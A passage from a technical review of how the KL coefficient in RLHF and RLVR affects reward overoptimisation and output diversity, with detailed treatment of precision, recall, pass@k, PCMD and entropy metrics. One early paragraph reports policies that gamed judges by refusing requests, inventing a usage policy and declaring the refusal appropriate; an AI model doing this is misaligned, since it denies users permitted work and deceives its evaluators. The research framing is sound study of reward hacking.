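A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't reliably predict how far a policy can be optimized against it. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank answers, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a broader mix of data scored 79.8, compared with 73.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the policy trained with the 13-billion-parameter model averaged only 61.6.

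The best beta also varies with the policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried six values from 0 to 0.2 on two small models, using the same gold reward model for both. It selected 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Averaging several reward models also reduces the error, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use their analysis to explain why this helps. If one of four models overrates an answer by 2.5 and the others score it correctly, the average overrates it by 0.625. At a beta of 0.1, that cuts the factor exp(error/beta) from 72 billion to about 500. Averaging helps much less if all the models make the same mistake.

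### High reward at a low beta

At the optimum, the measured reward rises as beta falls, whether or not the reward is accurate. A high reward at a low beta therefore shows only that training raised the measured reward, which is not enough to tell a real improvement from a harmful one. In the first table, the increase from 0.45 to 0.95 was almost all real improvement, while the increase from 1.06 to 1.48 came with a severe loss of actual quality.

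A separate evaluation can distinguish the two cases only if it doesn't share the reward's errors. Ivison and colleagues got their highest scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers, at the lowest beta they plotted. Their reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the test partly repeated the training signal. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell at the same beta.

Policies can learn to exploit even the gold judge. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training with judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies with very high gold scores. These policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.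 In 2022, Gao and colleagues had considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of them.

A reward is harder to exploit when it includes accuracy measured against correct reference answers. For such a reward, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* recommends a KL coefficient (beta) of zero. Without reference answers, the paper's reward measures only the similarity between answers to paraphrases of a question, which a policy could maximise by giving the same empty answer every time. In that case, the paper recommends starting with a beta of 0.05. It advises against choosing beta by the training reward, because the consistency reward rises as beta falls, and suggests having a model judge accuracy on a small held-out set instead.

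With the KL coefficient (beta) at 0.05, a Llama model trained this way on long-form questions from the Natural Questions dataset became more consistent, while its judged accuracy went from 61% to 59%. The paper justifies 0.05 by reporting that such runs did not collapse, not by comparing them with runs at zero. On short trivia questions, training for consistency alone even improved accuracy, perhaps because it is harder to give an empty answer when answers are short. The paper advises raising beta if wording grows more alike while judged accuracy or agreement in content falls, if answers become shorter or repetitive, or if the KL grows rapidly.

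## How precision, recall and diversity are measured

Since repeating one correct answer can earn as much reward as giving many different ones, researchers measure variety separately from reward. Many measures compare the model's outputs with a comparison distribution, which may be human writing, a larger model's output or the reference model's output. Precision is high when the model's outputs are plausible under that distribution, and recall is high when the model covers what the distribution contains. Other measures, such as entropy, use only the model's outputs.

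### Precision and recall from samples

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) introduced precision and recall for generative models because a single score can't distinguish poor outputs from missing variety. In the simplest definition, precision is the probability that an output drawn from the model could also have come from the comparison distribution, and recall is the probability that an output drawn from the comparison distribution could also have come from the model. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so its recall by this definition is always 100%.

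Sajjadi and colleagues compare probabilities instead. If p is the comparison distribution and q is the model,

recall = sum over outputs of min( p(y), q(y)/λ )

where λ sets how often the model must give an output, relative to p, to get full credit for it. Suppose p gives four answers, A to D, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a collapsed model gives A 0.997 and the others 0.001 each. Its recall is 0.40 when λ is 1, 0.70 when λ is 0.01 and 1 when λ is 0.001.

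These probabilities are hard to estimate for images or text. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, returned to the simple definition and used samples to estimate the region each distribution occupies. They converted 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images near each other. They drew a sphere around each real image that reached its third-nearest real neighbour, and did the same for the generated images using generated neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's sphere. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's sphere.

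When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues removed as much variation as possible from a face generator, their method gave it high precision and zero recall, as it should for a collapsed model. The 2018 method did worse because its precision fell along with its recall. They suspect that the near-identical images formed clusters containing no real images, so the 2018 method counted the generated images as unrealistic.

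Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) adapted the spheres to text in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They took 4,000 texts from each of the two sets being compared, embedded them with GPT-2 Large, compressed the embeddings and drew a sphere around each one that reached its fourth-nearest neighbour. In one check, they used news articles about world affairs and sport as the reference texts. A set with only world news scored low on recall, and a set that added business and science scored low on precision. MAUVE, an older single-number measure, rated the two sets almost the same.

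Precision and recall levelled off only at about 3,000 texts, and both rise towards 1 as the spheres reach more neighbours. Recall scores based on GPT-2 Large embeddings correlated at 0.99 with those based on GPT-2 XL, but at only 0.67 with those based on RoBERTa-large. Two recall figures are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same texts, embedding and number of neighbours.

### Outliers and shrinking modes

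A model that matches the comparison distribution exactly should score 1 on both precision and recall. But when Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) drew two sets of samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, they got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. A policy identical to its reference model could therefore appear to have lost a third of its variety.

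Outliers cause the opposite error. An isolated output has distant neighbours, so its sphere is large and may include real samples that the model can't produce. When Naeem and colleagues added the strangest outputs of an image generator to its normal ones, recall rose by more than 11% on one dataset and 15% on another. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (2024) found that a related estimator using four neighbours was also sensitive to a single outlier, but much less so when the number of neighbours was the square root of the sample size (about 63 for 4,000 texts).

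A third weakness, which matters more for RLHF, is that recall can stay high while samples concentrate in one mode. Naeem and colleagues started with ten equally common modes and gradually moved probability from nine of them to the tenth. Recall didn't fall until the tenth mode had about 90% of the samples. The few samples left in a shrinking mode are far apart, which probably makes their spheres large enough to keep covering it. A policy could therefore concentrate heavily on one way of solving a problem before recall fell.

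Coverage, their replacement for recall, draws spheres only around the real samples and counts how many contain at least one generated sample. In the ten-mode test, coverage fell steadily as the modes shrank. Adding the strange images raised it by less than 2%. For two identical distributions, its expected value approaches 1 − 1/2^k, where k is the number of neighbours, so it is about 0.97 with five. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) recommends taking the lower of recall and coverage, since outliers can only inflate recall.

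### Precision and recall from probabilities

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, use average log-probabilities in place of spheres:

overall precision = E_q[ log p(y) ]

overall recall = E_p[ log q(y) ]

Precision averages over the model's outputs, and recall averages over outputs from the comparison distribution. Higher is better for both, and with text both are zero or negative. For models trained on a reward, Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, add a score that uses only the behaviour they want to promote:

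target precision = E_q[ log target(y) ]

Adding and subtracting log p(y) inside the formula for overall recall gives

E_p[ log q(y) ] = E_p[ log p(y) ] − E_p[ log( p(y)/q(y) ) ] = −H(p) − KL(p || q)

where H(p) is the entropy of the comparison distribution. H(p) is the same for every model, so ranking models by overall recall means ranking them by their forward KL from p. The highest possible score is −H(p), which a model reaches only by matching p exactly. When p is the distribution of the training text, overall recall is the usual pretraining loss with its sign reversed.

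The formula does not include reward. If the reference model is also the comparison distribution, a policy that is never updated gets a perfect score, and any change to the policy lowers the score, even if the change is an improvement.

Overall recall also has no lower limit. Suppose 10% of the comparison distribution consists of a kind of answer that the model gives with probability 0.1. If training reduces that probability to one in a million, recall drops by 0.1 × ln(100,000), or 1.15, and every further tenfold reduction lowers it by another 0.23. Under the sphere method, losing the same answers completely would lower recall by at most 0.1.

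Overall precision can't exceed the log of p's largest probability. A model that always gives p's most probable output reaches that limit, so this completely collapsed model gets the best score. The table shows all three measures for the earlier four-answer distribution p, with a target distribution that gives D a probability of 0.97 and the other answers 0.01 each.

| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Overall precision | Overall recall | Target precision |
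|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to p | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −1.28 | −1.28 | −4.15 |
| Even | 0.25 each | −1.51 | −1.39 | −3.46 |
| Collapsed on A | 0.997, then 0.001 each | −0.92 | −4.15 | −4.60 |
| Collapsed on D | 0.001 each, then 0.997 | −2.30 | −6.22 | −0.04 |

The model that collapsed on A has the best overall precision, and the one that collapsed on D has the best target precision. The model identical to p has the best overall recall, although it gives the target answer only 10% of the time.

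Cha and Cho found much larger differences in a simulation with eight separate clusters of points. They fitted a single bell curve to all eight, which put its centre in the empty space between them. Its overall precision was −20.26 and its recall was −2.64. A second bell curve, trained on samples from a teacher that concentrated on three of the clusters, had an overall precision of −0.70 and a recall of −42.45. The difference in recall means the second curve's forward KL was about 40 nats larger.

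Target precision and the average reward can also diverge. In Cha and Cho's Gaussian experiments, a point at distance d from the target's centre has a reward of 10 × exp(−2d²), while its log-probability under the target falls by 10d². Moving a point from 2 units away to 3 barely affects its reward, which is already only 0.003 out of 10, but lowers its log-probability by 50. A few distant outputs can therefore dominate target precision. In the language-model experiments, the reward comes from the target model's own log-probabilities, so the two scores are not independent evidence.

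All three scores require a model that can compute probabilities. Nobody can compute the probability of a text under human writing in general, so Cha and Cho use a larger language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, as the comparison distribution.

### pass@k

If a program can check answers, there is a simpler way to measure coverage. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, every attempt fails with probability (1 − p)^k, so

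pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@10 of 10%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@k at large k therefore shows whether a model can still find rare correct answers.

In practice p is unknown. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) samples 256 answers, counts the c correct ones and calculates the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one:

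estimate = 1 − C(256 − c, k) / C(256, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer among the 256, the estimated pass@64 is 25%.

Averages over many questions can hide how a model's correct answers are distributed across them. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that is right half the time on every question with one that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 the first scores 99.9% and the second still 50%.

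Guessing can produce the same rise. If a model picks at random from a fixed set of possible answers, it scores as follows:

| Possible answers | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99% | 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 42% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |

Dragoi and colleagues found a case of this in a set of probability problems whose answers took only about 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts per problem, a model with no further training on such problems reached 100%. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparisons for the same reason.

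Dragoi and colleagues propose an alternative to pass@k called Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least a fraction τ of the time. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 5%, so pass@100 gives almost no information about reliability. On five kinds of mathematics problem, the untrained model solved 15% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1% at least four-fifths of the time.

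Pass@k also ignores differences between correct answers, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes. A policy that repeats one memorised solution scores 100% at every k, and so does the filtered model, which keeps every correct method in its original proportion.

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) turns pass@k into a precision-recall pair for programming problems. Precision is pass@1, and recall is pass@100 minus pass@1. A model that solves every problem at the first attempt therefore has a recall of zero, while a model that is right 5% of the time on every problem has a recall of 94%.

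### Variety within the model's own outputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, use three measures that need no comparison distribution:

- Distinct n-grams counts the different sequences of one to five words or tokens, with an adjustment so that short outputs don't score higher just for being short. Without the adjustment, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain three different word pairs out of four. Sixteen copies of "the cat sat" contain two out of 32.
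- Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the outputs' embeddings, which come from a model called Sentence-BERT.
- Inference-based diversity uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

They calculate each diversity measure in two ways. For per-input diversity, they sample 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, score each set of 16 and average the results. For cross-input diversity, they take one answer to each prompt and score all 500 together. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no per-input diversity but may still have high cross-input diversity. A model that starts every answer with the same stock paragraph has less of both.

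A collapsed policy scores low on per-input diversity, while a policy that hasn't moved from its reference model keeps that model's score, including any variety that comes from wrong answers. These measures don't separate useful variety from errors. Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that random words get a perfect score on Self-BLEU, a measure of word overlap between outputs. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which produces gibberish. Inference-based diversity rises when answers to a factual question contradict each other, even though they can't all be true.

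In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count only valid outputs when measuring diversity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and ran every program on a fixed set of inputs. A program is valid if it never crashes and always returns something, and two valid programs count as the same if they return the same results on every input. A model's effective semantic diversity is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples.

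This changed the ranking of the models. The base Llama 3.1 model was the most diverse by embedding distance, though very few of its programs were valid. Models trained on human preferences scored higher on effective semantic diversity. Their valid programs were less varied than the base model's, but these models wrote so many more valid programs that their total diversity was higher.

Shypula and colleagues also have a version that compares programs in pairs, and its flaw is that it counts a pair with one valid and one invalid program as fully different. Ten identical valid programs score 0, but replacing five of them with programs that crash makes 25 of the 45 pairs count as different and raises the score to 0.56. The simple count gives 0.1 in both cases.

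### Why a higher temperature often fails to raise recall

People usually get more varied text from a finished model by raising the sampling temperature. A temperature of t raises each next-token probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. Applying a temperature of 2 to the whole-answer probabilities of the model that collapsed on A would cut A's probability from 99.7% to 91% and raise overall recall from −4.15 to −2.16. Shifting probability to the other answers helps here because all four are acceptable.

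Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are unacceptable at any given point in a text. Verine and colleagues estimate that in programming problems about 0.03% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the next-token probability. A higher temperature makes neglected good tokens more likely, but also thousands of bad ones, and the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the answer. A 500-token answer has a 61% chance of containing no bad token if each token has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, but only a 0.7% chance if each token has a 99% chance.

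Verine and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, recall must eventually fall as the temperature rises. When they raised the temperature of a small model trained to write multiplication problems, its recall rose and then fell to zero. On programming problems and story writing, recall rose little or not at all before it fell. Lowering the temperature usually improved precision, so they recommend training a model for high recall and then lowering the temperature as needed. One of their training losses raised the recall of a small story-writing model from 8.9% to 12.6%, with precision almost unchanged at 81%.

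Later work supports the finding but shows that the useful temperature range can be wide. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), pass@100 on a set of programming problems rose to 91% at a temperature of 2.6, then dropped steeply near 3. But the correct programs remained similar in structure, with an average difference of 0.175, compared with 0.264 for a model fine-tuned for variety. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that intermediate temperatures generally produced the widest range of meaning within a conversation between models, and that some outputs at a temperature of 2 were barely coherent.

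A model's text can have the same entropy as its training data without having the same distribution. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found this with an OLMo model, whose entropy matched that of its training data at a temperature of about 1.9.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | Score of a policy that always gives one good answer | What it can miss |
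|---|---|---|
| Sphere-based precision | High | Loss of variety |
| Sphere-based recall | Near 0 | Modes that have become rare but still appear |
| Coverage | Near 0 | Bad outputs produced alongside good ones |
| Overall precision | High if the answer is common under p | Loss of variety |
| Overall recall | Very low | Whether the model gives the target answer often |
| Target precision | High if the answer is typical of the target | Loss of variety, even within the target |
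| pass@k | 100% if the answer is correct | Differences between correct answers, and lucky guesses |
| Distinct n-grams | Low | Nonsense, and one idea in many wordings |
| Embedding distance | Near 0 | Nonsense, and differences the embedding doesn't capture |
| Inference-based diversity | Low | Which of the contradictory answers is right |
| Entropy | 0 | Whether the varied outputs are any good |
| Effective semantic diversity | Low | Any fault that the validity check doesn't test for |

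## Measured effects of the coefficient on quality and diversity

If a larger beta keeps a policy close to a varied reference model, it should also keep the policy's answers varied, but reduce the reward somewhat. Several groups have tested this by training the same model with different betas. Most found that a larger beta lowered quality, and some also found that it made the answers more varied. In one often-cited experiment, however, a larger beta made the answers less varied.

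### Summaries with less variety

Kirk and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. The reference model was a copy that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and the main run used a beta of 0.05. With GPT-4 as judge, the RLHF model's summaries beat human-written ones more often than the fine-tuned model's did. This held both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which the training had not covered.

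Sixteen summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF, in both word sequences and embeddings. The inference-based measure, which counts contradictions, hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues repeated the comparison with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models. At 6.7 billion parameters, the distinct n-gram score fell from 0.79 for the fine-tuned model to 0.07 after RLHF, and the embedding distance fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Summaries of different posts lost much less variety. For the largest OPT model, the n-gram and embedding scores across different posts were the same before and after RLHF.

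They then trained LLaMA with betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A stronger penalty generally gave worse summaries, as expected, but it also reduced the variety among summaries of the same post. They concluded that adjusting beta could not trade quality for diversity.

This is more likely to result from training than from the optimum itself. At the optimum, a beta of 1 should give a distribution much closer to the fine-tuned model, which was the more varied of the two. But raising beta from 0.05 to 1 also multiplies the noise from the KL estimate by 20, and because the training code rescales the advantages, that noise can outweigh the reward. Comparing the final KL of each run would test this explanation, since a policy at a beta of 1 should have moved very little from the fine-tuned model.

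In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) found the expected trade-off between reward and diversity using the same base model but a different training method. Their method samples a batch of answers, for example 16, and trains the policy to imitate the one that the reward model scores highest. The loss also includes a forward-KL penalty, weighted by beta. The penalty lowered reward somewhat and greatly reduced the similarity between outputs, which they measured with METEOR, a word-matching score. They treated high similarity as a sign of reward hacking. The trade-off was easier to control when training started from a model that could already follow instructions.

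The loss in *SuperHF* helps explain why the penalty worked. If a round of training fully minimised it, the new policy would be a mixture:

new policy = ( selected answers + beta × reference ) / ( 1 + beta )

At a beta of 0.5, a third of the probability would always come from the reference model, so no answer could fall below a third of its reference probability. The reverse-KL penalty in PPO sets no such floor. Supervised training is also more stable. Across 100 runs with various settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged, while none of the *SuperHF* runs did. The two experiments differ in both the penalty and training stability, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

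### Paths through a graph

Human-preference rewards make it hard to tell useful variety from differences in quality. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a task with many equally correct answers. A one-layer transformer receives a start and an end point in a network of 100 nodes and writes a path between them. The reward is 1 if every step follows a real connection and the path reaches the end, and 0 otherwise. Supervised training on random paths produced the base model, which also served as the reference model.

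Without a KL penalty, the policy reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its diversity kept falling afterwards. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 paths for each pair and counted the distinct correct ones. By the end of training, the policy produced only one correct path per pair, and its accuracy on new pairs had begun to drop. They also prove that once the policy makes no errors, its expected forward KL from the uniform distribution over valid next steps cannot decrease with further training.

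With a penalty, they prove that training can only settle where each possible next step either has zero probability or satisfies

policy(step) ∝ base(step) × exp( chance that the step leads to a valid path / beta )

This is the usual formula applied to one step at a time. Suppose the two valid next steps, X and Y, always lead to a valid path, and all other steps never do. The base model favours X over Y by 10 to 1. The table compares a capable base model, which picks a valid step 66% of the time, with a weak one, which does so 6.6% of the time.

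| Base model | Beta | X | Y | Invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.5 | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Weak | 0.5 | 31% | 3% | 66% |
| Capable | 0.2 | 91% | 9% | 0.3% |
| Weak | 0.2 | 83% | 8% | 9% |

With the capable model, even a beta of 0.5 keeps Y available with a modest error rate, but the same penalty leaves the weak model's policy wrong two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues use this dependence on model capability to explain why some papers report that the penalty helps generalisation and others that it hinders learning.

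In the experiments, a larger beta gave more distinct correct paths and lower training accuracy. The penalty also limited overfitting, but it capped the gain on new pairs. All the runs started from the same base model, so only the formula supports the claim about base-model quality. The formula also allows zero probabilities, so a policy that no longer produces Y can stay that way at any beta.

### Counting different correct solutions

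The most detailed sweep with a language model is by d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They built a benchmark, ModeBench, whose checking program reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. It has five tasks:

- Graph: colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match.
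- Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a total.
- Python: write a function that returns a proper divisor of each of four numbers.
- MathIR: choose algebraic operations from a menu to solve an equation.
- PantryPlan: choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits.

Their diversity score is pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD. It is the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

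PCMD = 1 − sum over solutions of (share of correct answers using that solution)²

In practice, PCMD is the fraction of pairs of correct answers that use different solutions. If four correct answers use one solution and two use another, 8 of the 15 pairs mix the two solutions, so PCMD is 0.53. The quantity 1/(1 − PCMD) gives the equivalent number of equally common solutions, which is two for a PCMD of 0.5 and ten for 0.9.

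PCMD ignores wrong answers, so a model can't raise its score by being right more often. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, correctly answered 99% of the problems on the first three difficulty levels but had an average PCMD of 0.232. The most varied of the untrained models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.570, although it solved 27% of its problems.

Since the optimum preserves the reference model's mix of correct solutions, training at any positive beta should ideally leave the PCMD for a given problem unchanged. Training Qwen2.5-3B without a penalty lowered PCMD in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and the five tasks. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B without a penalty lowered it by about 99% on average.

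For the sweep, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with betas of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a correct answer keeps its reward of 1. Each task had 384 training problems and 128 test problems. They trained for eight passes over the data, with 16 new answers per update.

The study compared the penalty with replay. When the policy finds a new correct solution to a training problem, the program stores one example of it, up to 16 per problem. Training regularly returns to the stored examples and raises their probability, giving each solution equal weight however often the policy finds it. A solution therefore stays in training even if the policy doesn't sample it again.

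The table gives the results for two tasks. The rows without a penalty come from separate runs with the same model and method, five for PCMD and two for pass@8.

| Task | Training | PCMD | Equivalent solutions | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No penalty | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| PantryPlan | Beta of 0.3 | 0.931 | 14.5 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 2.3 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | No penalty | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
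| MathIR | Beta of 0.3 | 0.099 | 1.1 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 1.0 | 0.816 |

In PantryPlan, the strong penalty beat replay on both measures. The untrained model already had a PCMD of 0.91, so the trained policy ended about where the formula predicts. But staying broad helps a policy score well on this task. An answer is a string of six binary digits, one per ingredient, so only 64 answers are possible, and about 18 of them are correct on an average problem. Random strings would be correct 28% of the time on such a problem, with a pass@8 of 93% and a PCMD of 0.94. The result shows that a penalty can preserve a broad distribution, but it is little evidence of whether the policy learned to plan meals.

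A lucky guess is much less likely in MathIR, where the policy picks a sequence of one to four operations from a set of six. About 1,550 sequences are possible, and the benchmark lists five solution paths per problem. With a beta of 0.3, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are exp(1/0.3), or about 28, times the reference model's. If the reference model is correct 1% of the time, the optimal policy is correct 22% of the time and has a pass@8 of 86%. If the reference model is correct 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy has a pass@8 of only 20%, close to the penalised policy's score in MathIR. A weak reference model could therefore explain the low score even if training reached the optimum.

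The penalty's higher PCMD in MathIR is not a real advantage. Both scores are equivalent to barely more than one solution, and PCMD can only be calculated for problems with at least two correct answers. Pass@8 is 0.207, so this requirement excludes most of the test.

In Graph, no tested beta matched replay's combination of accuracy and diversity. On average across the three tasks where the untrained model solved enough problems to measure its PCMD, a larger beta preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8. Replay was also on average more accurate than the KL penalty at the same diversity. The penalty did better in Python and PantryPlan, where the reference model was already diverse.

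Equal weighting accounts for part of replay's benefit. When d'Aliberti and colleagues weighted stored solutions by how often the policy found them, eight samples contained 0.32 fewer extra solutions per problem, with no clear change in pass@8. Replay can only store solutions that the policy finds at least once. The experiments use a small model that answers without writing out its reasoning, so the best beta for long chains of reasoning could be quite different.

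### Starting with a penalty and removing it

A penalty that helps early in training may hinder the policy later, when it needs to move further from its starting point. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested a decreasing penalty on Gemma 4 E4B, a small model trained to turn questions into database queries. Beta was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. The comparison run had no penalty at any point.

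The schedule raised accuracy by 2.09 percentage points, or about 32 of the 1,534 test questions, when the model always chose its most probable next token. With a majority vote over 16 samples, the gain was 1.96 points. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without it. The run without a penalty lost most of its entropy within 40 steps and then stopped improving, while the run with the schedule was still improving after step 100.

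This agrees with Dymetman's small experiment, where a moderate beta early on reduced the later collapse. The result is weaker evidence about diversity, because Kakkar and colleagues compared the two runs on accuracy and entropy, not on the number of different correct queries. They also used the schedule on a 31-billion-parameter model, which became more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 73.7% but left pass@16 almost unchanged, at 77.2% compared with 76.9%.

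### Entropy as a warning sign

Many developers watch entropy during training because it takes little compute to measure, and they treat a sharp fall as a sign of collapse. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested how well entropy predicts performance by training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 problems with six training objectives. They varied the objective, not beta, but their comparison is relevant to any experiment that uses entropy to judge a penalty.

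Objectives with higher entropy did not consistently have higher accuracy or pass@64. With the 3B model, an objective called Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies but had the highest average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Another, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the model still answered 61% of MATH500 problems correctly. The two differed far more in pass@64, which was 93.2% for Clip-Cov and 85.6% for GTPO.

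One reason is that entropy averages over correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the average entropy per token is 0.2 in correct answers and 0.4 in incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time has an overall entropy of 0.30. If it becomes right 90% of the time and nothing else changes, entropy falls to 0.22, although its correct answers are as varied as before. Yu and colleagues found that incorrect answers had higher entropy in all 12 trained models. When they compared answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the models.

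Entropy also increases when a model words the same solution in different ways. Yu and colleagues therefore had a model group valid correct answers by solution strategy, with a human check on the groupings. They then calculated what share of the base model's effective number of strategies each trained model kept. The results below are for the 7B model on MATH500 and exclude Clip-Cov, whose training failed before the end.

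| Model | Accuracy | pass@64 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Ranking the trained models by the share of strategies they kept gives the same order as ranking them by pass@64. DAPO, the most accurate model, comes second to last in both rankings. At 3B the two rankings also largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Each objective was run only once at each size, so the link is suggestive, but it is plausible because repeated attempts help more when they use different methods.

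Slower entropy loss therefore can't by itself explain the higher accuracy in the database experiment. The early penalty may have preserved useful alternatives, or it may only have prevented a damaging early update.

### Sources of disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale of the rewards. With a beta of 0.3 in ModeBench, the optimal policy can raise the odds of a correct answer by at most a factor of 28, which is a real constraint on a hard task. Kakkar and colleagues divided rewards by their standard deviation. At a beta of 0.005, their optimal policy multiplies the odds by about 10^87 for each standard deviation of reward, so the penalty barely changes where training should end and can only affect the path it takes. The finding that a small beta helps in their setting is therefore compatible with the finding that a large one hurts in MathIR.

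The type of reward also affects what the penalty must do to preserve variety. With a 0-or-1 reward, it only has to counteract the collapse among tied answers. With a learned reward model, like the one in the summarisation experiment, it also has to counteract the preference for the top-scoring summaries.

Training length can reverse a comparison between runs with and without a KL penalty. In a ModeBench run with Qwen2.5-7B and no penalty, pass@8 on MathIR rose from 0.23 to 0.37 by update 576 and had fallen to zero by update 960. A penalty that slowed both changes would look harmful at update 576 and essential at update 960. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides the later fall. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports best checkpoints for three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems. GRPO with a beta of 0.001 averaged 42.6%, 52.8% and 48.7% over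 the benchmarks, and DAPO, which has no penalty, averaged 44.1%, 54.4% and 53.9%. DAPO also clips updates differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of beta. DAPO's accuracy collapsed after 400 to 1,500 steps. Lu and colleagues delayed the collapse beyond 2,000 steps without a KL penalty by varying the required answer format.

The effects an experiment can detect depend on its metric. Entropy and distinct n-grams can be higher just because a strong penalty preserves the reference model's wrong answers. PCMD excludes wrong answers, but a policy that is rarely correct can still score well on it. In the planning experiment, the count of distinct correct paths depends on both accuracy and variety. The count rose even though accuracy was lower, which is fairly strong evidence that the penalty preserved alternative correct paths.

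Across the experiments with verifiable rewards, training without a penalty usually narrows the range of correct solutions, and a large enough beta can preserve much of the reference model's range. This reduces quality only slightly when the reference model is often correct, but substantially when it rarely is. With learned rewards the evidence is mixed, and the PPO experiment on summaries contradicts the idea that raising beta reliably restores diversity.

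## When the reference model almost never shows the wanted behaviour

Suppose a developer wants a model to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and the reference model does so once in a million answers. Adopting such a rare behaviour incurs a large KL penalty. The model also has to produce the behaviour during training before it can be rewarded. Lowering beta reduces the penalty but doesn't make the model more likely to produce the behaviour in the first place.

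### The reward a rare behaviour needs

Let e be the reference model's probability of showing the target, and suppose the target earns more reward than everything else by a fixed gap. By the ratio formula, the optimum's odds of showing the target are

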